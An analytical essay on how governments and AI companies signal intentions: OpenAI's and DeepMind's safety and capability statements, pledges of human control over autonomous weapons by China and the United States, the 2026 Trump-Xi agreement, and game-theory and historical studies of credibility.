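OpenAI's reply would be cheap talk on its own, but shelving the model gives it some support. Robinson's criticism also deserves weight, because Robinson led the safety reports, saw closely how OpenAI handled risks, and gave up a job before criticising the company. But people leave employers for many reasons, and may have grievances that outsiders cannot see.

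Robinson could be right about OpenAI's culture, and OpenAI could also be right that it stops when it finds a serious problem. A company with poor habits may need emergency stops more often, so the pause and the shelved release do not refute the complaint.

To see how far such signals cancel, suppose an observer is initially 30% confident that OpenAI will put safety before speed when the two conflict. Suppose a company with those priorities is 1.5 times as likely as one without them to pause after an incident like this, four times as likely to shelve the model, and half as likely to lose its lead safety writer in this way. Multiplying these ratios triples the observer's odds, which raises their confidence to 56%. Without the resignation, it would be 72%.

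These ratios are invented, and combining them is valid only if the signals are independent. But the pause and the shelved release came within days of each other and may have been responses to the same pressure. An observer who ignores the pause for that reason reaches only 46%. The resignation would cancel both of OpenAI's acts completely only if it were six times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one.

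### Did DeepMind contradict itself about AI research?

A company can send crossed signals about capability as well as safety. In October 2026 Google DeepMind assessed whether AI was speeding up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, though humans remained involved.

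Decrypt reported some of the evidence that month. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, and DeepMind attributed the gap to more computing power and organisational investment.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, who had also signed Argon's launch announcement. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, although the phrase "recursive self-improvement" often suggests an AI system that rewrites itself without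 people. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

With that meaning, the interview fits the report's second finding. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models. This also fits the finding, because an agent can run many experiments while people still choose the goals and approve the results.

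The interview can also fit the first finding, because AI can contribute a lot without changing the overall speed. Suppose a laboratory's capability index rises by 10 points in one year. The next year's problems are harder, and the same staff working alone would raise it by only 7. If AI tools add 3, the index rises by 10 again. The laboratory's report of no acceleration would then be true, and so would its chief's statement that AI was a major factor, since AI produced 30% of the gain.

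Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, but AI could help a company test and package several versions of a model quickly without helping it discover better methods any sooner. Between 13 October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) with different trade-offs between speed and depth. The other three came out after Argon, so the interview covered models that the October report did not.

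The tension is over why Argon performed so well. It scored 23 points more on Artificial Analysis' index than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class, and 12 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. In October DeepMind credited computing power and investment for Argon's above-trend result. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included Argon, he was calling AI assistance a major cause within seven weeks. All three could have contributed, and AI agents may have helped DeepMind use its extra computing power well, but the two accounts emphasise different causes.

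Each account also suited its audience. Regulators and safety researchers read a safety report, and evidence of runaway acceleration would have led them to ask whether DeepMind could control it. Investors, customers and potential recruits read the Financial Times, and they like to hear that a laboratory's progress speeds up further progress. The October finding is stronger evidence about speed because it came with measurements that DeepMind can repeat for later models, while "major factor" could mean a tenth of the gain or most of it.

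## Do pledges of human control over weapons survive the military signals sent beside them?

A military that promises to keep people in control of its weapons has little it can publish as evidence, because that control depends on software and on orders to operators, and governments keep both secret. DeepMind, by contrast, can count how many code changes need human help and publish the figure for each new model.

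### Why autonomy is hard to see

A drone that circles over a battlefield and dives into enemy radars could work in two ways. It could send a picture to an operator and wait for approval, or it could attack as soon as its software recognises a radar. Both versions can have the same body, camera and warhead, and both leave the same wreckage. A military can also install both kinds of software and choose between them later, so a drone that waits for approval in an exercise may attack without it in a war.

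Older arms agreements relied on visible differences between weapons. In the early 1980s the United States added rounded fairings to the wings of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell them apart from other B-52Gs. A similar marking to show whether a weapon is autonomous could not be trusted, because a software update could make it false overnight.

An observer who watches a strike therefore learns almost nothing about whether the state is keeping its pledge of human control, because a state that breaks the pledge is about as likely to carry out a strike that looks the same as a state that keeps it.

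If radio jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator and the drone still attacks, nobody approved the attack at that moment, though the operator may have chosen the target beforehand. An attack on a vehicle that arrived after the jamming began is much stronger evidence of autonomy. Observers rarely get evidence this clear, and they get it only once fighting has started.

Research described in Just Security suggests that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after a mistake by an AI-directed system, perhaps because they want to punish a rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. If so, a government whose drone hits the wrong target has a strong reason to blame an operator, whether or not the operator was at fault. The other side will expect this, so even a truthful explanation may not calm it.

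*Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, takes military AI and autonomy as the first of its three case studies. It concludes more generally that leaders have to decide how and through which channel to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it, and that the openness that makes a signal convincing can conflict with security. A government could show a rival the code that makes its drones wait for approval, but the rival might then learn how to defeat them, for instance from what they do when they lose their link to the operator.

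CSET counts unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands, and the United States and China have both made such statements about military AI. It also lists "alternate design principles for AI-enabled systems" as a reducible cost. One example might be a drone that physically cannot fire without a signal from its operator. A military that always meant to keep operators in charge would give up far less by building it than one that planned to let drones choose their own targets. Rivals would still need a way to check that the drone had no hidden mode that let it fire without the signal.

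### China's offer of a ban

On 13 April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, China's delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous swarms of drones. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, considered the two announcements together in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons.

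The offer did not promise to stop building them. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, the Chinese delegates stressed that their proposal covered use only. China had also published a position paper a few days earlier that gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
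- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- they learn by themselves, in ways that exceed human expectations.

Kania points out that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside this definition if it had an off switch or could tell legitimate targets from others. Few generals would want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop. China would therefore have given up almost nothing under a ban on weapons that met the definition, whether or not it cared about human control.

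The Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly in 2011, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A drone swarm could easily meet this definition and still fall outside the ban that the diplomats proposed. Kania cautions that military thinking had changed since 2011, but suggests that the diplomats and the armed forces may not have been following the same approach.

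People who saw only a headline about China supporting a ban on "killer robots" would have thought the swarm contest contradicted that support, but anyone who had read the position paper would have seen no breach. The shared date is weak evidence of bad faith, because there is no sign that the air force timed its announcement for the Geneva talks.

In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper dropped that support and warned against conclusions that might hold back AI, yet within days its delegation called for a ban. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia had all rejected one. Kania describes China's shifting position as strategic ambiguity, which let it sound sympathetic to a ban while keeping its options open. She suggests that China may also have wanted to put pressure on democracies,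 where public opinion limits the armed forces more.

However, Kania gives a reason to believe China wants human control. The Chinese military centralises command and hesitates to give even its human officers much freedom. It exists to protect the Communist Party's rule, and unpredictable machines could threaten that. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. A military with these worries might keep a person in charge of its weapons even without a treaty. That person might only supervise, though, because the Chinese military seems fairly comfortable with a human "on the loop", who can intervene but does not direct each action.

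China later made this distinction explicit in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It called weapons with the five characteristics unacceptable, but highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they were always under human control. That control included the ability to suspend them at any time. By that standard, a swarm that chooses its own targets could count as "under human control" if somebody could call it back.

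Observers find the weapons as hard to judge as the pledges. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania found it difficult to evaluate Chinese systems that their makers described or advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized". Arms manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate autonomy and diplomats to play it down, so outsiders can hear conflicting accounts of the same drone.

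### What American policy permits

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people would read the phrase that way. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

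Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The United States also sponsored the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command and for countries to be able to switch off systems that malfunction. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version that November left this out, perhaps because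 a weaker text was easier for other countries to endorse.

In August 2023, between the two versions, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hicks also said that year that a human is always responsible for the use of force. Replicator was compatible with that statement, because the officer who launches a swarm is responsible for it even if nobody approves the individual targets. The programme reportedly delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline, so the announcement exaggerated American capability more than it contradicted American policy.

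Since then, the military has put more emphasis on speed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that Hegseth called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". It argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new, and that the urgent change is the use of modern AI in many more military settings. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force. A law would bind the government more tightly than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

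When the Pentagon expelled Anthropic for refusing to allow lethal autonomous warfare, it did not break the directive, which never ruled out such warfare. But the Pentagon gave up a leading supplier over this restriction, so it probably values the freedom to wage such warfare, even if it has no immediate plan to do so. The dispute was also about surveillance and whether suppliers could set limits at all, so it is not clear evidence about autonomous weapons alone.

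The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported in December 2026 that officials aim for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November. Officials wrote the memo for their own staff, so it is probably better evidence of their plans than a speech. The command's name will attract attention in Beijing, but no one can tell from it whether operators will approve each target.

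A rival may care more about the number of drones than about who controls them. An analysis published by the Hoover Institution found that earlier American work on autonomous weapons and human-machine teams had "evidently intensified" China's military modernisation. A credible promise of human control might ease fears of an accident, but thousands of drones that obey their operators perfectly would still threaten China.

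### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. China published a readout, its official account of the meeting, through its state news agency the same day (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump described the talks to reporters (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the interview at length.

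| Speaker | Words | What they cover | Whose view it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, in China's written readout | AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general | Xi's |
| Trump, to reporters | "joint guardrails" are needed | Not specified | Both leaders', according to Trump |
| Bessent, on television | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Every military decision by AI | Both leaders', according to Bessent |
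| Bessent, in the same sentence | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions | Both leaders', according to Bessent |
| Bessent, later in the interview | No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of major operations | Both leaders', according to Bessent |

Bessent's three descriptions would permit very different weapons. Suppose a general orders an attack by 200 drones, and each drone then chooses its own target. The attack satisfies the last description because a human was involved in launching it. It violates the broadest one if nobody takes part in choosing the targets, since each choice is a military decision. It satisfies the middle one unless a single drone strike counts as a "major" action. Even the broadest description requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean approving a target or just watching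 a screen.

China's readout does not mention military decisions. It says the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship, so Chinese officials were willing to record agreements, but it presents human control of AI as something Xi called for. The only views it attributes to Trump concern the general relationship and Taiwan. Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

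The leaders may still have agreed. China could have left the agreement out of its account to avoid questions about its own weapons, or a passing remark may not have made it into the official summary. But when President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both the American and Chinese accounts included an agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

When both governments' written accounts omit a claimed agreement, the omission can weaken the claim a good deal without disproving it. To use invented percentages, suppose an observer who has heard Bessent thinks there is a 70% chance that the leaders really agreed. Suppose also that both accounts would omit 40% of real agreements like this and 95% of exaggerated ones. Out of 100 such claims, 28 real ones and 28 or 29 exaggerated ones would be missing from both accounts, so the omission lowers the observer's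 confidence to about 50%.

Another reason for caution is that at least one earlier agreement the White House announced had no visible effect on China's official English. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent spoke of "SI" in November, but the English version of China's readout still used "artificial intelligence", though Xinhua's translators may simply have kept their usual term.

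China's phrase was not new either. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, had reported it in September, when Xi visited Washington. Repeating a general promise two months later shows that China's position is stable, but adds little evidence about Chinese weapons. The two English versions of the sentence in the readout also differ. Thorbecke quotes China as wanting to prevent the "security risks" of AI, while Xinhua's English text refers to "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, but an English reader may associate security with attacks and safety with accidents.

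Trump's "joint guardrails" also competed with his warning at the same summit that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because a government can oppose worldwide rules and still accept a narrow agreement with one rival. But Trump gave no details, so nobody outside the talks can tell which guardrails he would accept.

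Other American signals that week were about competition. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with" the agreement on military operations. The distinction is reasonable, because chip controls limit how much AI a rival can build, while the agreement is about who makes decisions. But a Chinese official who already doubted American goodwill would have had little reason to give one television interview more weight than a new export rule.

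### The UN decision

On 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that this followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

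The decision is a modest commitment, because a government can agree to negotiate and then block every draft. But the talks will make it harder to stay vague about "human control". An official can leave the term undefined in a television interview, but diplomats will have to decide whether it means approving each target, supervising a group of weapons or ordering the operation.

Bessent may still have described the Shenzhen agreement accurately, despite the American proposal. Washington could want a human to launch every major operation and still oppose a binding rule that might cover every small drone. It can now put Bessent's words into a text that other governments can examine. If neither the United States nor China proposes that wording, it will be harder to believe that the leaders agreed on anything specific.

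### Are the pledges cover, or just loosely worded?

Governments may make these pledges to look responsible while building whatever weapons they want. Or they may intend to keep the pledges, which still allow the weapons because "human control" can mean so little. The table compares the pledges with the military acts that accompanied them.

| Pledge | Military act | Does the act break the pledge as written? |
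|---|---|---|
| China offers to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, April 2018 | The air force announces a drone-swarm contest | No, because the ban would not cover development |
| The revised Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment, January 2023 | Replicator aims for thousands of autonomous systems | No, because the directive permits autonomous weapons |
| Bessent describes an agreement on human involvement, November 2026 | The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command | Not so far, and later only if its weapons act with less human involvement than the agreement requires |

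None of these acts clearly broke a pledge, which supports the view that the pledges and the military signals are compatible. But a government that wanted cover would also choose a pledge that let its weapons programmes continue. China's 2018 definition looks most like cover, because it left out almost any weapon that a military would want. Directive 3000.09 looks less like cover, because it openly allows autonomous weapons and sets up a review. It misleads mainly people who assume that human judgment means human approval.

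One way to tell the explanations apart would be to ask each government to accept its own definition as a binding rule. China could accept a ban on weapons that people cannot suspend, and the United States could accept a rule that a human must launch every major operation. These rules would take away options only from a government that wanted to go further later, so a sincere one could accept without changing its plans.

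This test is weaker for weapons than for something easier to inspect. An insincere government might sign because it expected nobody to detect a breach, and a sincere one might refuse because it feared undetected cheating by others. A government's response would therefore need support from evidence about the weapons themselves.

The best evidence would come from a conflict between a pledge and a useful weapon. If a new drone failed a government's own standard, delaying or redesigning the drone would suggest that the government took its pledge seriously, while changing the standard, especially repeatedly, would suggest that the pledge was cover for weapons development. As far as the public record shows, neither China nor the United States has yet given up a weapon to keep a promise of human control.

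Outsiders are more likely to see such a choice in the United States. American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and to report periodically until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If those reports showed that reviewers had rejected or delayed some weapons, the directive would be much more convincing. China has no comparable public process, so observers know less about whether its military keeps its pledges, though that secrecy is not evidence that it breaks them.

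Staffing could show what a military means by control in practice. Suppose ten operators supervise 200 drones, and each drone finds one target during a ten-minute attack. Each operator then has 20 targets to check, with an average of 30 seconds for each. With two operators, the average falls to six seconds, and approval would be little more than a formality. Budgets, training courses and control stations are harder to hide than code, although software that handles routine checks could justify fewer operators.

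A low number of operators would show that a government did not intend a person to consider each target carefully, even if its diplomats had let audiences believe it did. It would not prove that the government had broken a loosely worded pledge. If the Autonomous Warfare Command opens on schedule, its staffing and training plans could provide some of this evidence about a year before the UN experts are due to finish their text.

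## Why do different audiences read the same signals differently?

When Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television, American voters, Chinese officials and arms negotiators could all hear the same words, but each group had its own concerns and its own idea of why he was speaking. A sender can tailor a private message to one listener but has to address every audience at once in public, and each listener then has to consider how the others affect what the sender says.

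### One message, two listeners

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed this problem in 1989 in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. In their model, a sender knows which of two things is true and can communicate only by cheap talk. Each listener then chooses between two actions and does best when the action fits the truth. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener's choice.

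A listener who hears a claim in private has reason to believe it only if the sender benefits from that listener knowing the truth, whatever the truth is. When the sender addresses two listeners publicly, what matters is whether the sender benefits overall from both knowing the truth. A sender who would lie to one listener in private may therefore tell the truth in public, because the lie would lose more with the second listener than it would gain with the first.

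Suppose a company knows whether its new AI model is powerful or ordinary. Either way, it wants investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is ordinary, so neither group should believe what it hears in private. Convincing investors is worth 20 to the company if the model is powerful, but only 10 if it is ordinary, because disappointed investors soon leave. Convincing regulators is worth 20 if the model is ordinary, but only 10 if it is powerful, because regulators would eventually find out. In public, a company with a powerful model does best to say so, gaining 20 with investors and giving up 10 with regulators. A company with an ordinary model does best to admit it, gaining 20 with regulators and giving up 10 with investors. Both groups can therefore believe what the company says in public, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call "mutual discipline".

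A second listener can also ruin communication, an effect called "subversion". A government might want to tell an ally the truth about its weapons but mislead a rival. If misleading the rival is worth more to the government than informing the ally, neither should believe what it says in public.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students, who earned money according to their choices. In each round, a computer tossed a virtual coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then announced heads or tails, truthfully or not. The listeners then chose their actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in threes. Each game for three combined two of the games for pairs, so the researchers could see what adding a listener changed.

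In the table, a listener "followed" a message by choosing the action that would be best if the message were true. The payoffs are the sender's, in points.

| Game for three | Sender's payoff if both follow the truth | Sender's payoff if both follow a lie | Messages that were true | First listener followed | Second listener followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 35 | 0 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
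| Mutual discipline | 30 | 20 | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| One-sided discipline | 25 | 15 | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 10 | 15 | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 0 | 35 | 56% | 55% | 70% |

In all ten comparisons that Battaglini and Makarov made, senders responded to a second listener as the theory predicted. In the mutual discipline game, senders had the same payoffs as the company in the example above. They told the truth 43% of the time when facing one listener alone, 63% when facing the other alone, and 94% when facing both together.

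Listeners did less well. In the subversion game, the first listener had nothing to fear from the sender and followed 97% of messages when the two were alone, but only 22% when a hostile second listener was present. The theory predicts some loss of trust, but this drop was too large, because 80% of the messages were still true. If these listeners rejected true and false messages equally often, they chose correctly only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

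In the game of one-sided discipline, the sender wanted to fool the second listener but gained more by informing the first. The second listener could therefore have trusted the message, but followed it only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players looked at their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other listener gave the sender a reason to tell the truth. This can explain only part of the result, because players who faced the same sender alone followed 56% of messages. Listeners made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, especially in the games they found hardest.

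A foreign official who reads an American AI company's public statements could make the same mistake by dismissing a financial filing just because the company is hostile. The company may have every reason to mislead a rival country, but American investors can sue if a claim in the filing is false. The official also has a harder task than the students, because he or she has to guess who else a statement was for, while the students could see exactly what the sender stood to gain from each listener.

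### What the White House noticed during the Berlin crisis

Governments also have to pick out the important signals from thousands of others. From 1958 to 1963 the Soviet Union pressed the United States, Britain and France to give up their position in West Berlin, at times with threats of war. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 documents from those years to find out which Soviet signals worried the White House.

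Katagiri and Min took the private statements from State Department cables and the public ones from an American service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. They used White House papers to see how officials judged Soviet willingness to use force. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand and trained a statistical model on them to classify the rest. For Soviet actions, they went through 1,601 New York Times articles and found 91 hostile events, mostly Soviet or East German forces stopping or detaining military convoys.

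They then compared the signals with the White House papers week by week. The table shows how much one extra signal eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry, as a share of the weekly average of about 2.5. The ranges come from analyses with and without controls for things like elections and other disputes.

| Soviet signal | Increase in worried documents |
|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12–15% |
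| Private threat from a senior official | 5–8% |
| Public threat from a senior official | 2–3%, not distinguishable from zero |

Private threats counted for more than public ones, which is surprising because public threats are harder to back down from and so, on the usual theory, should count for more. Katagiri and Min argue that public statements are too noisy for this to work, because they are more numerous and are aimed at voters, allies and rivals at once. Senior officials' public statements did vary more in how threatening they were, with a variance about one and a half times that of their private ones. The difference persisted in the most dangerous months of 1961, when public threats should have been clearest.

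The evidence that actions mattered more than words is stronger than the evidence that private words mattered more than public ones. The estimate for senior officials' public threats is so imprecise that their true effect could have been as large as that of private threats. The private statements also reached Washington in cables from American diplomats, who had already chosen and summarised what seemed important, and this may explain some of their clarity. Influence is inferred mainly from timing, so if an event provoked both Soviet threats and American worry, the threats could seem to have caused the worry, although most results held when the analysis used signals from a week earlier.

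Actions can attract attention and still mislead. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to enforce a ceasefire alone if the United States would not help. Late on 24 October, President Nixon's administration tried to show resolve by putting American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert level, DEFCON 3. According to Katagiri and Min, the alert perplexed the Soviet leadership. Many Soviet leaders decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, and others did not realise how serious the alert was. The Soviet Union would probably have responded by mobilising more forces if Brezhnev had not opposed doing so.

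An observer who thought Nixon ordered the alert because of Watergate could learn little from it about American resolve. A president in that much trouble at home might order an alert whether or not he was prepared to fight, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. A private message also helped cause the alarm, since Brezhnev made his threat in a letter to Nixon. Katagiri and Min nonetheless treat the threat as one of the public signals that caused the standoff, and credit private communication with ending it.

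### Selective reading within one government

People in the same government can also disagree about a signal. Yarhi-Milo studied how they judge an adversary's long-term aims in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. The article compares three explanations:

- observers look at costly behaviour, such as invasions, withdrawals and arms control treaties
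- observers look at changes in military strength
- observers attend selectively, so that leaders rely on vivid impressions and their own theories, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's weapons.

Vivid information is concrete, personal and emotionally engaging, like a meeting with a foreign leader rather than a table of missile numbers. Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons partly because forces are hard to hide and easy to track over time. They then use the expertise they have built up to answer questions about intentions too.

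Yarhi-Milo tested these explanations on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Selective attention fitted the evidence best overall, even though two of the cases should have favoured the other explanations. German military power grew enormously before the Second World War, and Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that required great sacrifices in the late 1980s.

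Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers had access to much the same information. The Soviet Union was building up its forces and intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, but it also signed a treaty to limit nuclear weapons. The Soviet intervention in Ethiopia in 1978 alarmed Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, much more than Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state. Carter said the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything else the Soviets had done during his presidency.

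The invasion was costly as well as vivid, so Carter's reaction alone does not show which explanation is right. The disagreement between the advisers is stronger evidence, because the other two explanations give no particular reason to expect it. Yarhi-Milo accepts that the evidence on the intelligence agencies in the Carter years fits two explanations equally well. Analysts may have counted weapons because that was their expertise, or because weapons really were the best guide. The study also does not try to determine who was right about the adversary.

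A similar split over AI is plausible. A president who has met Xi may trust a personal impression of whether he wants restraint, while an intelligence agency counts chips and data centres. The agency's figures would be more precise, but they would mainly measure capability.

*The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srebro Rathbun, argues that the cost of a signal depends partly on how the observer perceives it. Its evidence comes from two survey experiments on members of the American public, about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Reassuring signals most changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least. People who already distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the same signals, so the two groups' views moved further apart.

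Different starting beliefs alone would not produce this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawk thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is sincere and a dove thinks there is a 60% chance. If both think a concession is three times as likely from a sincere rival, the hawk moves to 43% and the dove to 82%, so the gap between them hardly changes. But if the hawk thinks the rival gave up almost nothing, and so considers the concession only 1.1 times as likely from a sincere rival, the hawk moves to 22% while the dove still moves to 82%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 60.

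The two accounts suggest different problems for a government that wants to reassure a rival about AI. If Yarhi-Milo is right, a costly signal may fail because the rival's leaders never notice it. If Kertzer and his co-authors are right, those leaders may notice the signal and still deny that it was costly. But Kertzer's respondents were members of the public, and officials who study a rival for years may judge costs more carefully.

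### AlphaGo and the American state

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, at Go. The win was a scientific achievement for DeepMind and excellent publicity for Google. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in China the following year, observers thought Google was also trying to win goodwill so it could return to the Chinese market, according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017). China's censors banned live broadcasts of the match.

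The Chinese military was another audience, and it held high-level seminars on AlphaGo. Kania notes that it was learning from a game, when it had traditionally learned from other countries' wars. Its strategists concluded that AI could help commanders make decisions in war, and some expected combat to become too fast for people to follow.

Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate the effect of AlphaGo's release. The method, synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison series that followed a similar path beforehand. The study found that the release led to a significant increase in military publications about AI. A closer reading of the texts supported the idea that the writers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power.

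Publications show what military researchers were writing about, not what China's leaders believed. American defence policy had also started to emphasise advanced technology by then, which gave Chinese researchers a reason besides AlphaGo to take an interest in AI. But the method at least separates the jump after AlphaGo from the existing trend.

The Chinese reading was partly reasonable. A government can buy what its companies build, and Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has since made awards to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But AlphaGo was almost no evidence of the American government's intentions, because the government had not made the decision to build it and DeepMind was based in London. Chinese observers were not alone in treating DeepMind as American, since Kania called AlphaGo a demonstration of the sophistication of American AI.

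American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese companies. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreigners find it harder to tell peaceful from military uses of a technology when companies are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industries are closely connected. Since the 1990s, American policy had allowed China to buy sensitive technology for civilian purposes but blocked sales that would significantly help its military. As Chinese companies seemed to grow closer to the state and the military, officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military uses, and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot warns that a single case cannot show whether the argument holds elsewhere.

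If two governments each treat the other's companies as part of the state, an ordinary product launch can look like an act of government. The companies have little reason to prevent this misreading, because they are usually talking to customers and investors.

### Selling chips to China while talking to Americans

American officials have often had to defend chip policy to critics at home while China listened. When the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, officials described the rules as a narrow measure against China's military. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Kot contrasts these statements with the views of analysts who thought the rules were meant to stop China from becoming an economic equal. One semiconductor expert said that five years earlier such rules would have sounded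 like an act of war.

Yoder explains why assurances like Raimondo's have little credibility. A state with hostile aims has an incentive to claim that an unfriendly act concerns only an issue that matters little to the other side. An American government that wanted to hold back China's whole economy would therefore also have said that it was worried only about weapons.

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to sell in China under American export limits. The American government blocked its sale there in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal on American television by saying that China was not getting America's best, second-best or even third-best chips. He added that the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

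These remarks were a reasonable answer to Americans who feared that the sales would help a rival. To a Chinese official, they described the H20 as both inferior and a trap. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some of China's senior leaders found the remarks insulting, and that Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Beijing may have believed Lutnick because he was speaking to someone else. The United States wanted China to buy the chips and had no reason to insult its customers, so his remark looked like an honest account of American policy. But Lutnick also had a reason to exaggerate, because he had to persuade sceptics that the sales were harmless. A Chinese official who took that into account would have discounted the remark somewhat.

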